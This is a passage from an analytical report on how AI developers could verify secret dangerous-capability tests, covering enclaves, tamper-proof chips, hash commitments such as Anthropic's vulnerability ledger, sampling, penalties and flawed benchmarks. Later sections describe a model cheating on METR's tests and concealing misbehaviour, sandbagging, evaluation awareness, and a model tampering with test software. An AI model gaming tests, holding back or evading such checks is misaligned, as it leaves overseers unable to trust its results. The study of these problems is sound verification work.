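The model ran only 10 per cent slower in the enclave than on the same number of ordinary cores, but the enclave more than doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues say their prototype cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure is for ordinary processors without an enclave. By the prices in their table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

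Most of this overhead comes from running without a GPU. At 1.84 tokens a second, a million-token version of the 100 tasks would take six days, even with such a small model. FlashProve could prove the same amount of text from a far larger model in 2.5 hours. Schnabl and colleagues think an enclave with a GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times, while Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5 per cent for the H100.

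If the lower figure holds for large models, enclaves are far cheaper than proofs. Without FlashProve's 72- to 94-fold overhead, the longest version of the invented test would take four to five months on one H100 instead of 29 years, and cost about $10,000 instead of $760,000.

Compression could affect the verdict as well as the cost. The uncompressed model scored 7.5 points higher than the one in the enclave, partly because it had greater precision and partly because it could take in more text at once. A would welcome such a loss, since a model that solves 62 tasks at full precision might solve only 56 after compression. The agreement should therefore require a test of the full model or set a lower threshold for the compressed one.

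### Whom a checker still has to trust

A checker who relies on an enclave has to trust the chip maker, because every attestation depends on the maker's keys. Anyone who obtained those keys could forge an attestation for an enclave that didn't exist. The checker also has to trust the cloud operator, which physically controls the machines, and the software's developers, because a valid attestation shows only that a program is running, and the program may have flaws.

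Even large companies make mistakes in such software. WhatsApp uses enclaves to summarise users' messages without letting its owner, Meta, read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the firm's audit of the system, which found 28 issues. Eight were serious enough to let attackers get around the privacy protections. An enclave for A's test would need a similar audit, and the auditors would have to look for ways to falsify the score as well as ways to steal the model or the tasks.

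Research from 2025 and 2026 found that attackers with physical access to a server can defeat the protections of some enclaves. A has a strong motive to read E's tasks or forge a low score, and if it owns the machines, it can work on them in private for as long as it likes. A bank that rents an enclave may not worry much about such attacks, because a cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own customers.

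B would therefore want the test to run in a building that A doesn't control. But then A would have to send its most valuable weights, in encrypted form, to somebody else's machines, where a flaw in the enclave could expose them. Google avoided this problem by using its own cloud. A compromise would be to keep the machines at A's site, with seals and cameras that inspectors chosen by A and B could check.

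Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each reader can decide which result to believe. This makes the score harder to forge, but it also puts the secrets in more places from which they could be stolen. Suppose each of three enclaves independently has a 5 per cent chance of being broken. The chance that A can forge all three results is 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one enclave leaks is 14 per cent.

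### Which tests fit in an enclave

| Type of test | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with answers that a program can mark | Good | Everything happens inside the enclave |
| Attacks on a single program | Fair | The target can run inside too, but adds software to review |
| Long answers that experts mark | Partial | Experts have to read the answers outside |
| Attacks on a simulated network | Poor | Many machines and tools have to communicate |
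| Uplift trials with human participants | None | The enclave can't record what people do |
| Laboratory work | None | The enclave can't observe the experiment |

Tools make a secret test harder to run. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, the model sends commands to many machines and reads their replies. To keep the exercise secret from A, AISI would have to run the whole network in enclaves, and both sides would have to approve every program on it. The machines would also have to connect to one another, which a ban on sending data is meant to prevent. The largest models raise a similar difficulty because they need many chips, and the 2024 trial's organisers warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal secrets about a model.

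A model that can hack might also attack the test software from inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help, because if a model altered its weights or its test environment, the hashes would no longer match and the enclave would stop. But the measurement they describe covers software only as it loads. They note that an administrator who could log in to an enclave could change its code after the chip had signed the hashes. A model might do the same, so the system would have to keep measuring throughout the test.

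In an uplift trial, an enclave could show which model the participants used and what output they received, but not whether anyone helped them or how well they did. It also couldn't show whether a culture grew in a laboratory.

### The 100 tasks in an enclave

Suppose a program can mark 70 of the 100 secret tasks, and the other 30 need a simulated network or an expert. A registers the hash of its model, E registers the hash of those 70 tasks, and a cloud company that neither of them controls starts the enclave. B has no secret to send in, but it can rebuild the software and check the attestation, as A and E do.

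If the model solves fewer than 30 of the 70 tasks, it can't reach 60 even by solving all the others, so the trigger hasn't been met. If it solves 60 or more, the trigger has been met regardless of the other tasks. If it solves 30 to 59, the enclave result is inconclusive, and E has to test the model on the remaining tasks in the ordinary way. The enclave could report only which of these three ranges the score fell in, which would hide the exact number from everyone.

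B no longer has to trust E to report this part of the score honestly, and A never gets the tasks, so it can't train a model to fail them. A could still give the model weak prompts or upload a model that isn't its best. Schnabl and colleagues' third step would expose A if it sold customers a stronger model than the one it had registered, but not if it kept the stronger model for its own use.

### Chips built for checking

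*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could address both undeclared models and physical attacks. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor", which could read everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a system that wiped the signing key and other secrets and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be public and strong enough to withstand tampering by a state.

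The guarantee processors could run private evaluations, as an enclave does. They could also issue signed receipts for all the work their chips did, and combine the receipts into a general statement, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing. A could use the receipts to account for its data centres' full capacity. If they covered 97 per cent of what A's chips could have done in a quarter, any undeclared training on those chips would have to fit within the other 3 per cent.

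Guarantee processors could even enforce a trigger by requiring a test at regular intervals during training and stopping the run once the model passed a threshold. A, B and C could lock their chips into this rule for, say, a year, and each could verify that the others had done so. A's training would then stop at 60 even if A wanted to continue.

Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theoretic model to test whether an agreement between states would last. They find it stable if the other states can detect cheating early enough to keep the cheat's chance of winning the race at or below 75 per cent. This assumes that racing without an agreement carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that winning is at most about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If losing and catastrophe are both worth 0 and the agreement is worth 1, cheating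 is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is roughly the same as keeping the agreement.

Petrie and colleagues expect that the physical security and the checking software could take several years to develop. The processors could check only claims that a computer can test automatically, which rarely include the claim that a model is safe. They could not detect work on chips outside the scheme, so inspectors or intelligence agencies would still have to look for hidden data centres. Petrie and colleagues also consider it a very difficult open problem to stop developers from training models to underperform on tests. Whoever sets the rules would gain great power over how people use the chips, so the researchers suggest requiring several major states to approve any rule change.

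## Committing to evidence now and releasing it later

Proofs and enclaves can't yet handle the longest tests, or any test that depends on people or a laboratory. For these, A could keep its evidence secret while the evidence is dangerous and release it later. B worries that A would alter the evidence to its advantage before releasing it. A commitment scheme prevents this by having A publish a fingerprint of the evidence now, so that A can later prove it has changed nothing since.

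### How a commitment works

Suppose A has a file containing its test records and score. A picks a long random number, hashes it together with the file, and publishes the hash. Months later, A "opens" the commitment by releasing the file and the number, and anyone can hash them and check that the result matches the published hash. A can't substitute a different file, because finding one with the same hash would take far more computing power than anyone has.

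The random number prevents B from guessing the evidence and checking the guess against the hash. If A hashed only the sentence "Our model solved 63 of the 100 tasks", B could hash the same sentence with all 101 possible scores in well under a second and see which hash matched A's. With a random number of 128 binary digits, B would also have to guess that number, which has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. A long technical file is already hard to guess, but adding the number takes almost no effort.

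A matching hash proves that the file existed when A published the hash and that A hasn't altered it. The date is only as reliable as the record of publication, so A should send the hash to B and C on the day it commits, or publish it somewhere A can't edit. The hash doesn't prove that the file is complete or important, or even that it's true, since A could have invented the log before hashing it.

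A could also publish contradictory commitments, such as one hash for a score of 52 and another for 63, then open whichever suits it. The agreement should allow only one hash per test, require A to open every hash it publishes, and treat any unopened hash as a met trigger.

### The Mythos Preview hashes

Anthropic used commitments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) claimed that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Maintainers had so far patched less than 1 per cent of them, so publishing the details would have helped attackers exploit the rest.

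The post describes a few flaws that maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines over a network. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, which the researchers thought would be hard to turn into a working attack. The most serious was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD that gave anyone on the internet full control of a server running a common file-sharing service. The model found that flaw and wrote the attack without human help after the initial request.

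For other flaws, the researchers published at least 15 hashes, each of a flaw report or an exploit. The hidden documents concern browsers, the Linux kernel, cryptography libraries and a smartphone's lock screen, among other things. The researchers promised to replace each hash with a link to the document no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after reporting the flaw to the affected party. If Anthropic had reported all the flaws by 7 April, the last document would have been due by 20 August. Readers can't work out the actual deadlines because they don't know when Anthropic reported each flaw.

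The researchers concede in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about the files' contents, which "could be empty". They don't mention adding a random number before hashing. Omitting it is probably safe for pages of technical detail that nobody could guess word for word, but not for a test score.

Anthropic published an update on 22 May, halfway through the 90 days it had allowed itself for a public report. It estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. It gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most of the 90-day windows were still open, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and maintainers, some of whom had asked Anthropic to slow down, already had more reports than they could handle.

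The same day, Anthropic opened a public ledger of hashes, which reveals each finding in stages. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, an entry shows only a hash and a date. After Anthropic sends its report, the entry also shows the flaw's severity, and when the disclosure window closes, it also shows the software and the type of flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an opened entry by downloading the file behind it, hashing the file and comparing the result with the hash in the ledger. The file includes the severity estimate Claude had given when Anthropic made the hash, so Anthropic can't quietly correct an exaggerated estimate later.

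By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had 37,966 candidate flaws, had reported 5,087 to maintainers, and knew of 629 patches. The ledger held 7,349 entries. The dashboard doesn't count how many hashes Anthropic has opened. The ledger uses a longer type of hash than the April hashes, so nobody can look them up there. One of the April hashes concerns a flaw in an unnamed program for running virtual machines that could let a guest system write to the host's memory. The ledger now lists a flaw that sounds much like it in Firecracker, Amazon's software for running virtual machines, but a reader would need the original document to confirm the match.

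### What critics could and couldn't check

An unopened hash gives a reader no more information about a flaw than a bare claim that the flaw exists. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was finding many flaws, almost none of which had been patched, and asking readers to trust it without details.

Anthropic replies that published details will always lag behind what a model can do, because releasing them earlier would put users at risk. That justifies the secrecy, but it doesn't give Schneier anything to check. Evidence about old flaws is more useful to him, since Anthropic can publish it at once. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws that Mozilla had already patched in its Firefox browser. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos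 Preview, it produced 181. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla also found and fixed 271 flaws in a later version of Firefox, so part of the evidence came from an organisation fixing its own product.

*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) describes other problems, found when Garrity examined the ledger in June for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. The ledger showed 27 fixed flaws and had not changed since its launch almost three weeks earlier. Ten findings were still sealed past the 90-day mark, and 168 more would reach it within 30 days.

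In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixed flaws among 2,736 entries about five months into the project, after a large update, while Anthropic reported 421 patches on its dashboard. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude can't see. Readers could discover the gap only because Anthropic had opened the entries.

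Garrity also found 245 withdrawn entries, more than were fixed, and questioned Anthropic's claim that over 90 per cent of reviewed findings were real. A withdrawal doesn't always mean a false finding, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details, which changes the file's hash. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public sees only the old hash and its date, and can't tell a false finding from a spelling correction. This would be a serious loophole for a capability trigger, because A could withdraw a hash of 63, publish a hash of 52, and call the change an edit. A should therefore have to open withdrawn commitments too.

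The dates have a similar weakness. In May Anthropic described the ledger as a way to prove that a finding existed and when Anthropic committed to it. By November it was warning that the dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. The printed date alone therefore proves nothing, but an outsider who saved a copy of the ledger can prove that a hash was there by a certain day.

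### Drawing a random sample

A checker doesn't have to open every commitment to learn whether most of them are sound. Suppose a developer publishes 5,000 hashes and 20 per cent of the files behind them are worthless. If someone draws 20 at random, the chance that all 20 prove sound is

(1 − 0.2)²⁰ ≈ 0.012

or about 1 per cent. So 20 sound files are strong evidence that fewer than a fifth are worthless. They are weaker evidence against a smaller problem, because if 5 per cent were worthless, all 20 would still prove sound 36 per cent of the time. A checker who wants a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one bad file in that case needs to draw 59.

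If the developer chooses the 20 files, they show nothing about the rest, because even if 99 per cent of the files were worthless, the developer would have 50 good ones to choose from. The April hashes are also a sample chosen by the developer, since Anthropic decided which flaws to write about.

Outside experts have reviewed far more of Anthropic's findings than that, but apparently not a random selection. By 22 May they, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. The reviewers judged 90.6 per cent to be real and confirmed 62.4 per cent as high or critical. Anthropic applied the second rate to the whole list to estimate that it contained nearly 3,900 such flaws. This assumes that the unreviewed findings are as good as the reviewed ones. If Anthropic sent the most promising first, the true number is lower, and only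 1,094 had been confirmed by then. Reviewing a random 200 of the remaining 4,450 would have given the confirmation rate among them to within about 7 percentage points.

The developer must publish all its hashes before the sample is drawn, and it can't draw the sample itself. A and B could draw it jointly, using another commitment. A commits to a secret number from 1 to 5,000, B announces its own number in the same range, and A then reveals the secret number. They add the two numbers, subtract 5,000 if the sum is over 5,000, and open the file with the resulting number. Neither can steer the result, because each chose without knowing the other's number. If A refuses to reveal its number, the agreement should count that draw as a failure.

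Someone then has to read the files. For flaws that a developer has already reported, the maintainers are the obvious choice, because nobody new would have to see the details. Each could tell E whether the flaw was real, and E would publish only the total. For unreported flaws, E or a government cybersecurity agency could test the sampled files on an offline machine at the developer's office. An agency that also breaks into foreign networks would be a poor choice. For biology, the readers would have to be vetted specialists, and a sample at least limits how much dangerous material each sees.

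Sampling is better at checking a claim that a model can do something than a claim that it can't. Suppose A's model solves 63 of 100 tasks, but A marks four of the successes as failures so that it can report 59. If E draws 20 of the task records at random, it has a 40 per cent chance of missing all four. Drawing the 20 from the 41 tasks that A marked as failures cuts that chance to 6 per cent. These records are also mostly less dangerous to read, because in an honest file they contain no working answers. But no sample can reveal a second test or a second model that A never committed to.

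### When to open the evidence

| Rule | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| After a fix | The details are less useful to attackers | There is no deadline if nobody fixes the flaw |
| After a fixed period | Everyone knows the date, and maintainers have a reason to hurry | It can expose a flaw that nobody has fixed |
| After a safety review | Permanent hazards can stay secret | There is no deadline, and reviewers may fear blame for a leak more than for a delay |

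When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, it promised to reveal the hidden details "after a fix is in place". Under its general policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), the company aims to share details with defenders after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is earlier. It generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

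Garrity thinks these two statements contradict, but both can hold if the first release is a short notice. If a patch comes out on day 30, Anthropic would announce the flaw that day and wait until day 75 to explain how to exploit it. The policy also allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress, a 7-day target when attackers are already using a critical flaw, and other changes in "extenuating circumstances", so an outsider can't easily tell whether a late release breaks the policy or falls under an exception.

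In the April post, the countdown to releasing the evidence starts when Anthropic reports a flaw, and by November Anthropic had reported only about 13 per cent of its candidate flaws. Some of the others will turn out to be false, and human reviewers can check only so many at a time. But a developer that decides when to report also decides when it has to release the evidence, so the countdown for a capability trigger should start on the day of the test.

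Other kinds of evidence may need a longer wait. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers for biology allow details of a model's weaknesses to spread more widely after a set time, and the Forum gives 12 months as an example.

Delaying disclosure works well for software flaws because maintainers can fix them. After most users have installed a patch, the details are much less useful to an attacker but still useful for checking the developer's claim. But an attacker can still compare the old and new code to find out what the patch fixed. AI makes this easier. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The model selected 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote successful attacks for more than half of those. One of the more difficult attacks took less than a day and cost under $2,000. As models get faster at this, users have less time to install a patch before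 attacks begin, even if the developer keeps its own account secret.

No one can patch the human body in the same way. A vaccine or drug may take years to develop, may not work against a modified pathogen, and won't reach everyone. A fixed release date for instructions on making a pathogen would only postpone the harm. A safety review could keep the instructions secret indefinitely, but then the public would never see the evidence behind the commitment.

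For biology, A can still publish the hash and later show the file only to E, who would read it in a secure room, confirm that it matched the hash, and publish a conclusion. The public would learn that A had not rewritten its records between the test and the review, but would have to trust E about the contents. Flaws in a model's safeguards fall between the two cases, because a developer can repair a model that it runs on its own servers but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

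### Acting before the evidence is public

A capability trigger can't wait for any of these dates. Under the 90-plus-45-day rule, A could keep scaling for 135 days before the public saw the evidence. A therefore has to act on a provisional verdict, and prove later that the verdict was right:

1. On the day of the test, A publishes a hash of the full record and announces "met", "not met" or "cannot rule it out".
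2. Unless the verdict is "not met", A stops scaling the same day.
3. By an agreed date, A opens the commitment to E, which checks the record against the hash and the verdict.
4. If the record contradicts a "not met" verdict, A pays a penalty and stops.

The hash keeps A from altering the record while E waits. A could still forge the record before hashing it, but it would have little time if the test software sent B a new hash every few minutes, each covering the whole record so far.

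The penalty should apply to false records, not to honest mistakes. Suppose A's model scores 58, and a month later someone finds a better prompt that raises the score to 62. A should stop then, but fining it for the earlier score would give developers a reason not to look for better prompts.

Whether the penalty deters a lie depends mostly on how long the evidence stays sealed. Let *g* be what A gains from each day of forbidden scaling, *T* the number of days until E opens the evidence, *q* the chance that E then detects a lie, and *F* the fine. Lying pays if

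g × T > q × F

With invented values of $10 million a day for *g* and 90 per cent for *q*, the fine has to exceed these amounts:

| E opens the evidence after | A's gain from lying | Fine needed | Chance that A gets a decisive lead first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $70 million | $78 million | 2% |
| 135 days | $1.35 billion | $1.5 billion | 28% |
| 365 days | $3.65 billion | $4.1 billion | 59% |

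The last column assumes a 20 per cent chance in each quarter that secret scaling puts A decisively ahead.

Suppose the three developers agree on a fine of $1.5 billion and a delay of 135 days, which is just enough to deter A. But C has found a promising new method and expects to gain $60 million a day. It would make $8.1 billion by lying and expect to lose $1.35 billion, so the fine would not deter it. C breaks even after 22.5 days, so the same fine would make lying unprofitable if E opened the evidence for private review within three weeks. The public could still wait 135 days for the dangerous details, or never see them.

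Each developer should deposit the fine with a third party in advance, so that a guilty one can't refuse to pay or contest it in court for years. A penalty in time may be fairer than one in money when the developers value a lead so differently. If C had to stop for two days for every day it had gained, the penalty would grow with the offence. B and C could also make their restraint conditional on A's honesty, so that they would be free to scale if A lied.

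None of these penalties deters a developer that expects to gain a decisive lead before anyone checks. If C gains that lead, it may be able to ignore the fine, the enforced stop and its rivals' response. The agreement would have to make such a developer stop at every test and resume only after E has opened the evidence and confirmed "not met". C would then gain nothing from delay, because each day would cost it $60 million. If E took a week and C had to run a test every quarter, C would lose about 8 per cent of the year, even if its model never came near 60.

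## Whether a hidden test measured the danger

A's score of 52 may be a poor guide to whether the model is dangerous, even if A commits to its records in advance, runs the test in an enclave and proves its arithmetic. The tasks may contain mistakes, A may have used weak prompts, or the model may have held back. The verdict may also depend on a scoring rule that nobody thought much about. B can't check for these problems because it isn't allowed to read the test.

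### Errors in the tasks

In 2026 the makers of two well-known tests found far more mistakes in them than they had expected. Neither test measures a dangerous ability, but experts had checked both.

SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming problems. In each, a model must repair a fault in real software, and a program then tests the repair. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three engineers had independently reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the flaws they reported. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had serious flaws. Most often, the tests rejected correct repairs that differed from the original in some detail.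 To pass one problem, for example, a model had to create a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem's description.

That makes 82 faulty problems, or about 16 per cent of the full set, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. Suppose 16 of the 100 secret tasks also reject correct answers and are no harder or easier than the rest. A model that can do 70 of the tasks would then score about 59, and A would carry on scaling.

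FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research organisation Epoch AI, is private except for twelve problems. When Epoch AI first released the test, it estimated that 7 per cent of the problems were wrong. According to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42 per cent in all.

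Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the revision, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. A capability trigger depends on a model's score, not its rank. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.5 solved 35.4 per cent of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. After the revision the figure was about 75 per cent, The Decoder reports. The same model would have fallen well short of a 60 per cent trigger before the revision and met it afterwards.

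The corrections probably don't explain the whole rise. The earlier figure corresponds to 17 of 48 private problems. Even if GPT-5.5 had been right all along about the 12 problems that Epoch corrected, its score would have risen to only 29 of the 41 remaining problems, or 71 per cent. A different set-up or luck may account for the rest of the rise.

### Whether a few vetted experts are enough

The usual reply to the worry that a test on making pathogens contains errors is that a few vetted experts can review the tasks in private. Nobody proposes letting the public check them. FrontierMath gives this reply some support, because Epoch found and corrected mistakes in the benchmark without publishing the private problems.

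Publication also damages a test in ways that can hide its faults. OpenAI found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the description, for some SWE-bench problems, evidently because they had seen these in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, in at least one case by using memorized information about the software's later release notes. Faulty tasks can therefore lower a score on a public test while memorization raises it, and nobody can tell the size of either effect from the total.

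But the same two cases show that one round of expert review isn't enough. Three engineers reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified and still let in at least 82 faulty ones, and Epoch's first estimate of its error rate was too low by a factor of about six. The engineers who found the faults outnumbered those who had missed them on each problem, and they knew which problems a strong model kept failing. Reviewers of a secret test could have both advantages if E showed them the models' failed answers and repeated the review for each new generation of models.

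Reviewers also need different interests. A will complain about faulty tasks that raise its score, but not about ones that reject correct answers, because those help keep its score below 60. B would complain about those, but B can't see the tasks. The agreement could let B and C each nominate a vetted reviewer who may tell E about a faulty task but may not tell B or C what is in it.

Some flaws in a test show up only when a model finds an unexpected solution. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a private problem that the model solved by a shortcut the problem's author hadn't known about. In a test of dangerous abilities, a shortcut like that could make a model look more capable than it is. Reviewers therefore need to read some of the successful answers too, and these are the most hazardous documents in A's files.

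### How a scoring rule can decide the verdict

METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

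| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given, because the estimate is far outside the range the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first result is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The last is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, but based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A trigger tied to this test alone would have given no usable answer.

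Each rule has some merit. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do. But it can badly understate a dangerous ability, because a model may cheat on a task that it could also have solved honestly. In a hacking test, breaking into the test system may itself demonstrate hacking ability, whereas a stolen answer in a biology test reveals very little about the model's ability in biology.

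Suppose A's model solves 54 of the secret tasks honestly, cheats on 12 and fails 34. If cheating counts as failure, its score is 54 and A carries on. If cheating counts as success, its score is 66 and A stops. If E leaves out those 12 tasks, the model has solved 54 of 88, or 61 per cent, and A must stop if the threshold is 60 per cent but not if it is 60 tasks. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm any of these calculations, because all three are correct.

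The developers should therefore settle the rule before the test. The best rule is probably for E to repair the test and rerun the 12 tasks. Until then, E's verdict should be "could not tell".

Someone must also decide what counts as cheating, and that judgement can vary between tests. METR found 19 cheating runs for Claude Opus 4.6 and five for Opus 4.5, but warns that it used different test systems and didn't look for cheating in the same way. If A's evaluator searches more thoroughly for cheating than B's, the two scores aren't comparable, even under the same rule.

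### From test scores to laboratory work

A sound test with a sensible scoring rule can still measure the wrong thing. By 2025, leading models were outscoring experts on questions about biological knowledge, procedures and troubleshooting. Few studies had tested whether the models helped people do hands-on laboratory work, and those had ten participants or fewer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the 153-participant trial, the largest public trial of its kind. The researchers randomly assigned novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together stood in for recovering a virus. Independent judges assessed the results. The researchers registered their analysis plan before learning which participants had used the models.

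In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the main series of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the group without them, so the models didn't help on this measure.

Because so few people finished, however, the trial could have missed a large effect. If language models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 per cent, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. In an analysis they added after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the separate tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have hindered people slightly, made no difference, or helped a good deal.

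A trigger worded as "no significant uplift" is easy to satisfy with a small trial, because small trials seldom find anything significant. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends an equivalence test instead. Researchers first state the largest uplift they would tolerate, and they can claim safety only if the data show that the true uplift is below it. The paper also recommends trials large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, such as a fivefold improvement.

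By that standard, the pooled estimate is fairly reassuring about a single task, since 2.62 is well below 5. It is less reassuring about a long project, because small gains can multiply. If each of three independent steps became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would become 2.7 times as likely. The participants' low completion rate is some evidence that gains didn't multiply here, but only nine people finished.

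A trial of mid-2025 models also can't settle what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. Large trials take months to plan and run, and Vaccaro and colleagues worry that evaluation would stall if every new version needed one. They suggest using past trials to work out how uplift rises with scores on cheaper tests, then running a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passes a limit. This is a reasonable plan for A, B and C, although with so few good trials, the first predictions would be little better than guesses. As with any proxy test, the relation also may not hold for the next model.

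### Weak elicitation and models that hold back

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 32 per cent of FrontierMath's problems in OpenAI's own test but only 11 per cent in Epoch AI's, and elicitation may explain the difference. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that OpenAI may have given the model better tools or more computing time, or tested it on a different set of problems. A comment relayed in the online post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* attributes OpenAI's result to letting the model reason for much longer than ordinary users could. That November, Epoch made its limit on the text a model could process per problem ten times higher, because more and more models were reaching it.

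Evidence that a model can't do something therefore has to include a serious attempt to make it do so. METR thought Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this standard. It had few complaints about the five redactions, but one of its two main objections was that the report contained "very limited evidence" of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

The main evidence was a survey that asked 16 Anthropic employees whether better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three said this was likely and two thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, which left no one who thought it could happen. They may have had good reasons, but METR suspected that the follow-up had pressured them, and it doubted that such a survey would reliably catch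 a worrying new ability. METR also wanted more predictions that a test could prove wrong, and stronger elicitation, such as training the model further on the task.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, partly because Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A model that A doesn't release won't have that evidence.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August Risk Report kept the risk from automated AI research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests.

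Sandbagging is a further reason to doubt a low score, because a model that holds back can get one even when testers have worked hard. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic considered whether sandbagging might be distorting its picture of its models' abilities. A related problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that a model may then behave differently than it would elsewhere, and has found signs of such awareness in some of its own test runs.

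METR's other main objection to the Opus 4.6 report centred on evaluation awareness. METR expected the model to be able to recognise many of Anthropic's artificial scenarios, and thought readers could learn little from the results unless someone investigated how often this happened and how it changed the model's behaviour. The objection was about tests of behaviour, but the same doubt applies to a capability test that a model has some reason to fail.

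An absence of warning signs is hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, and had told METR about them. If later models showed much less of this behaviour, METR might become more worried, since the models could have become better at avoiding detection. METR adds that a traditional test before release can't resolve this, because doing so takes deep access to a company's internal systems.

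For a capability trigger, testers can at least check whether a result fits the model's other results. Suppose A's model does well on harmless tasks that need similar skills, and its earlier results suggest that it should solve between 50 and 60 of the secret tasks. If it solves 31, E should find out why before announcing "not met". This check catches only large shortfalls. A model that could solve 62 tasks but solves 57 would avoid the trigger, and its score would look normal.

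### What developers can disclose about a secret test

A and E can tell B a good deal about the quality of the test without giving away a dangerous answer.

| What to disclose | What B can judge from it | What B still can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and computing power spent on elicitation | Whether A made a serious effort | Whether A tried the right methods |
| The scoring rule, including attempts allowed and the treatment of cheating | Whether another reasonable rule would change the verdict | Whether the markers applied it correctly |
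| The reviewers' names | Whether they are qualified and independent | What they overlooked |
| Results on a released sample of tasks | Whether those tasks are clear and fairly marked | Whether the rest are as good |
| Predictions registered before the test | Whether A understands its own model | Whether A has predicted only what it already knew |

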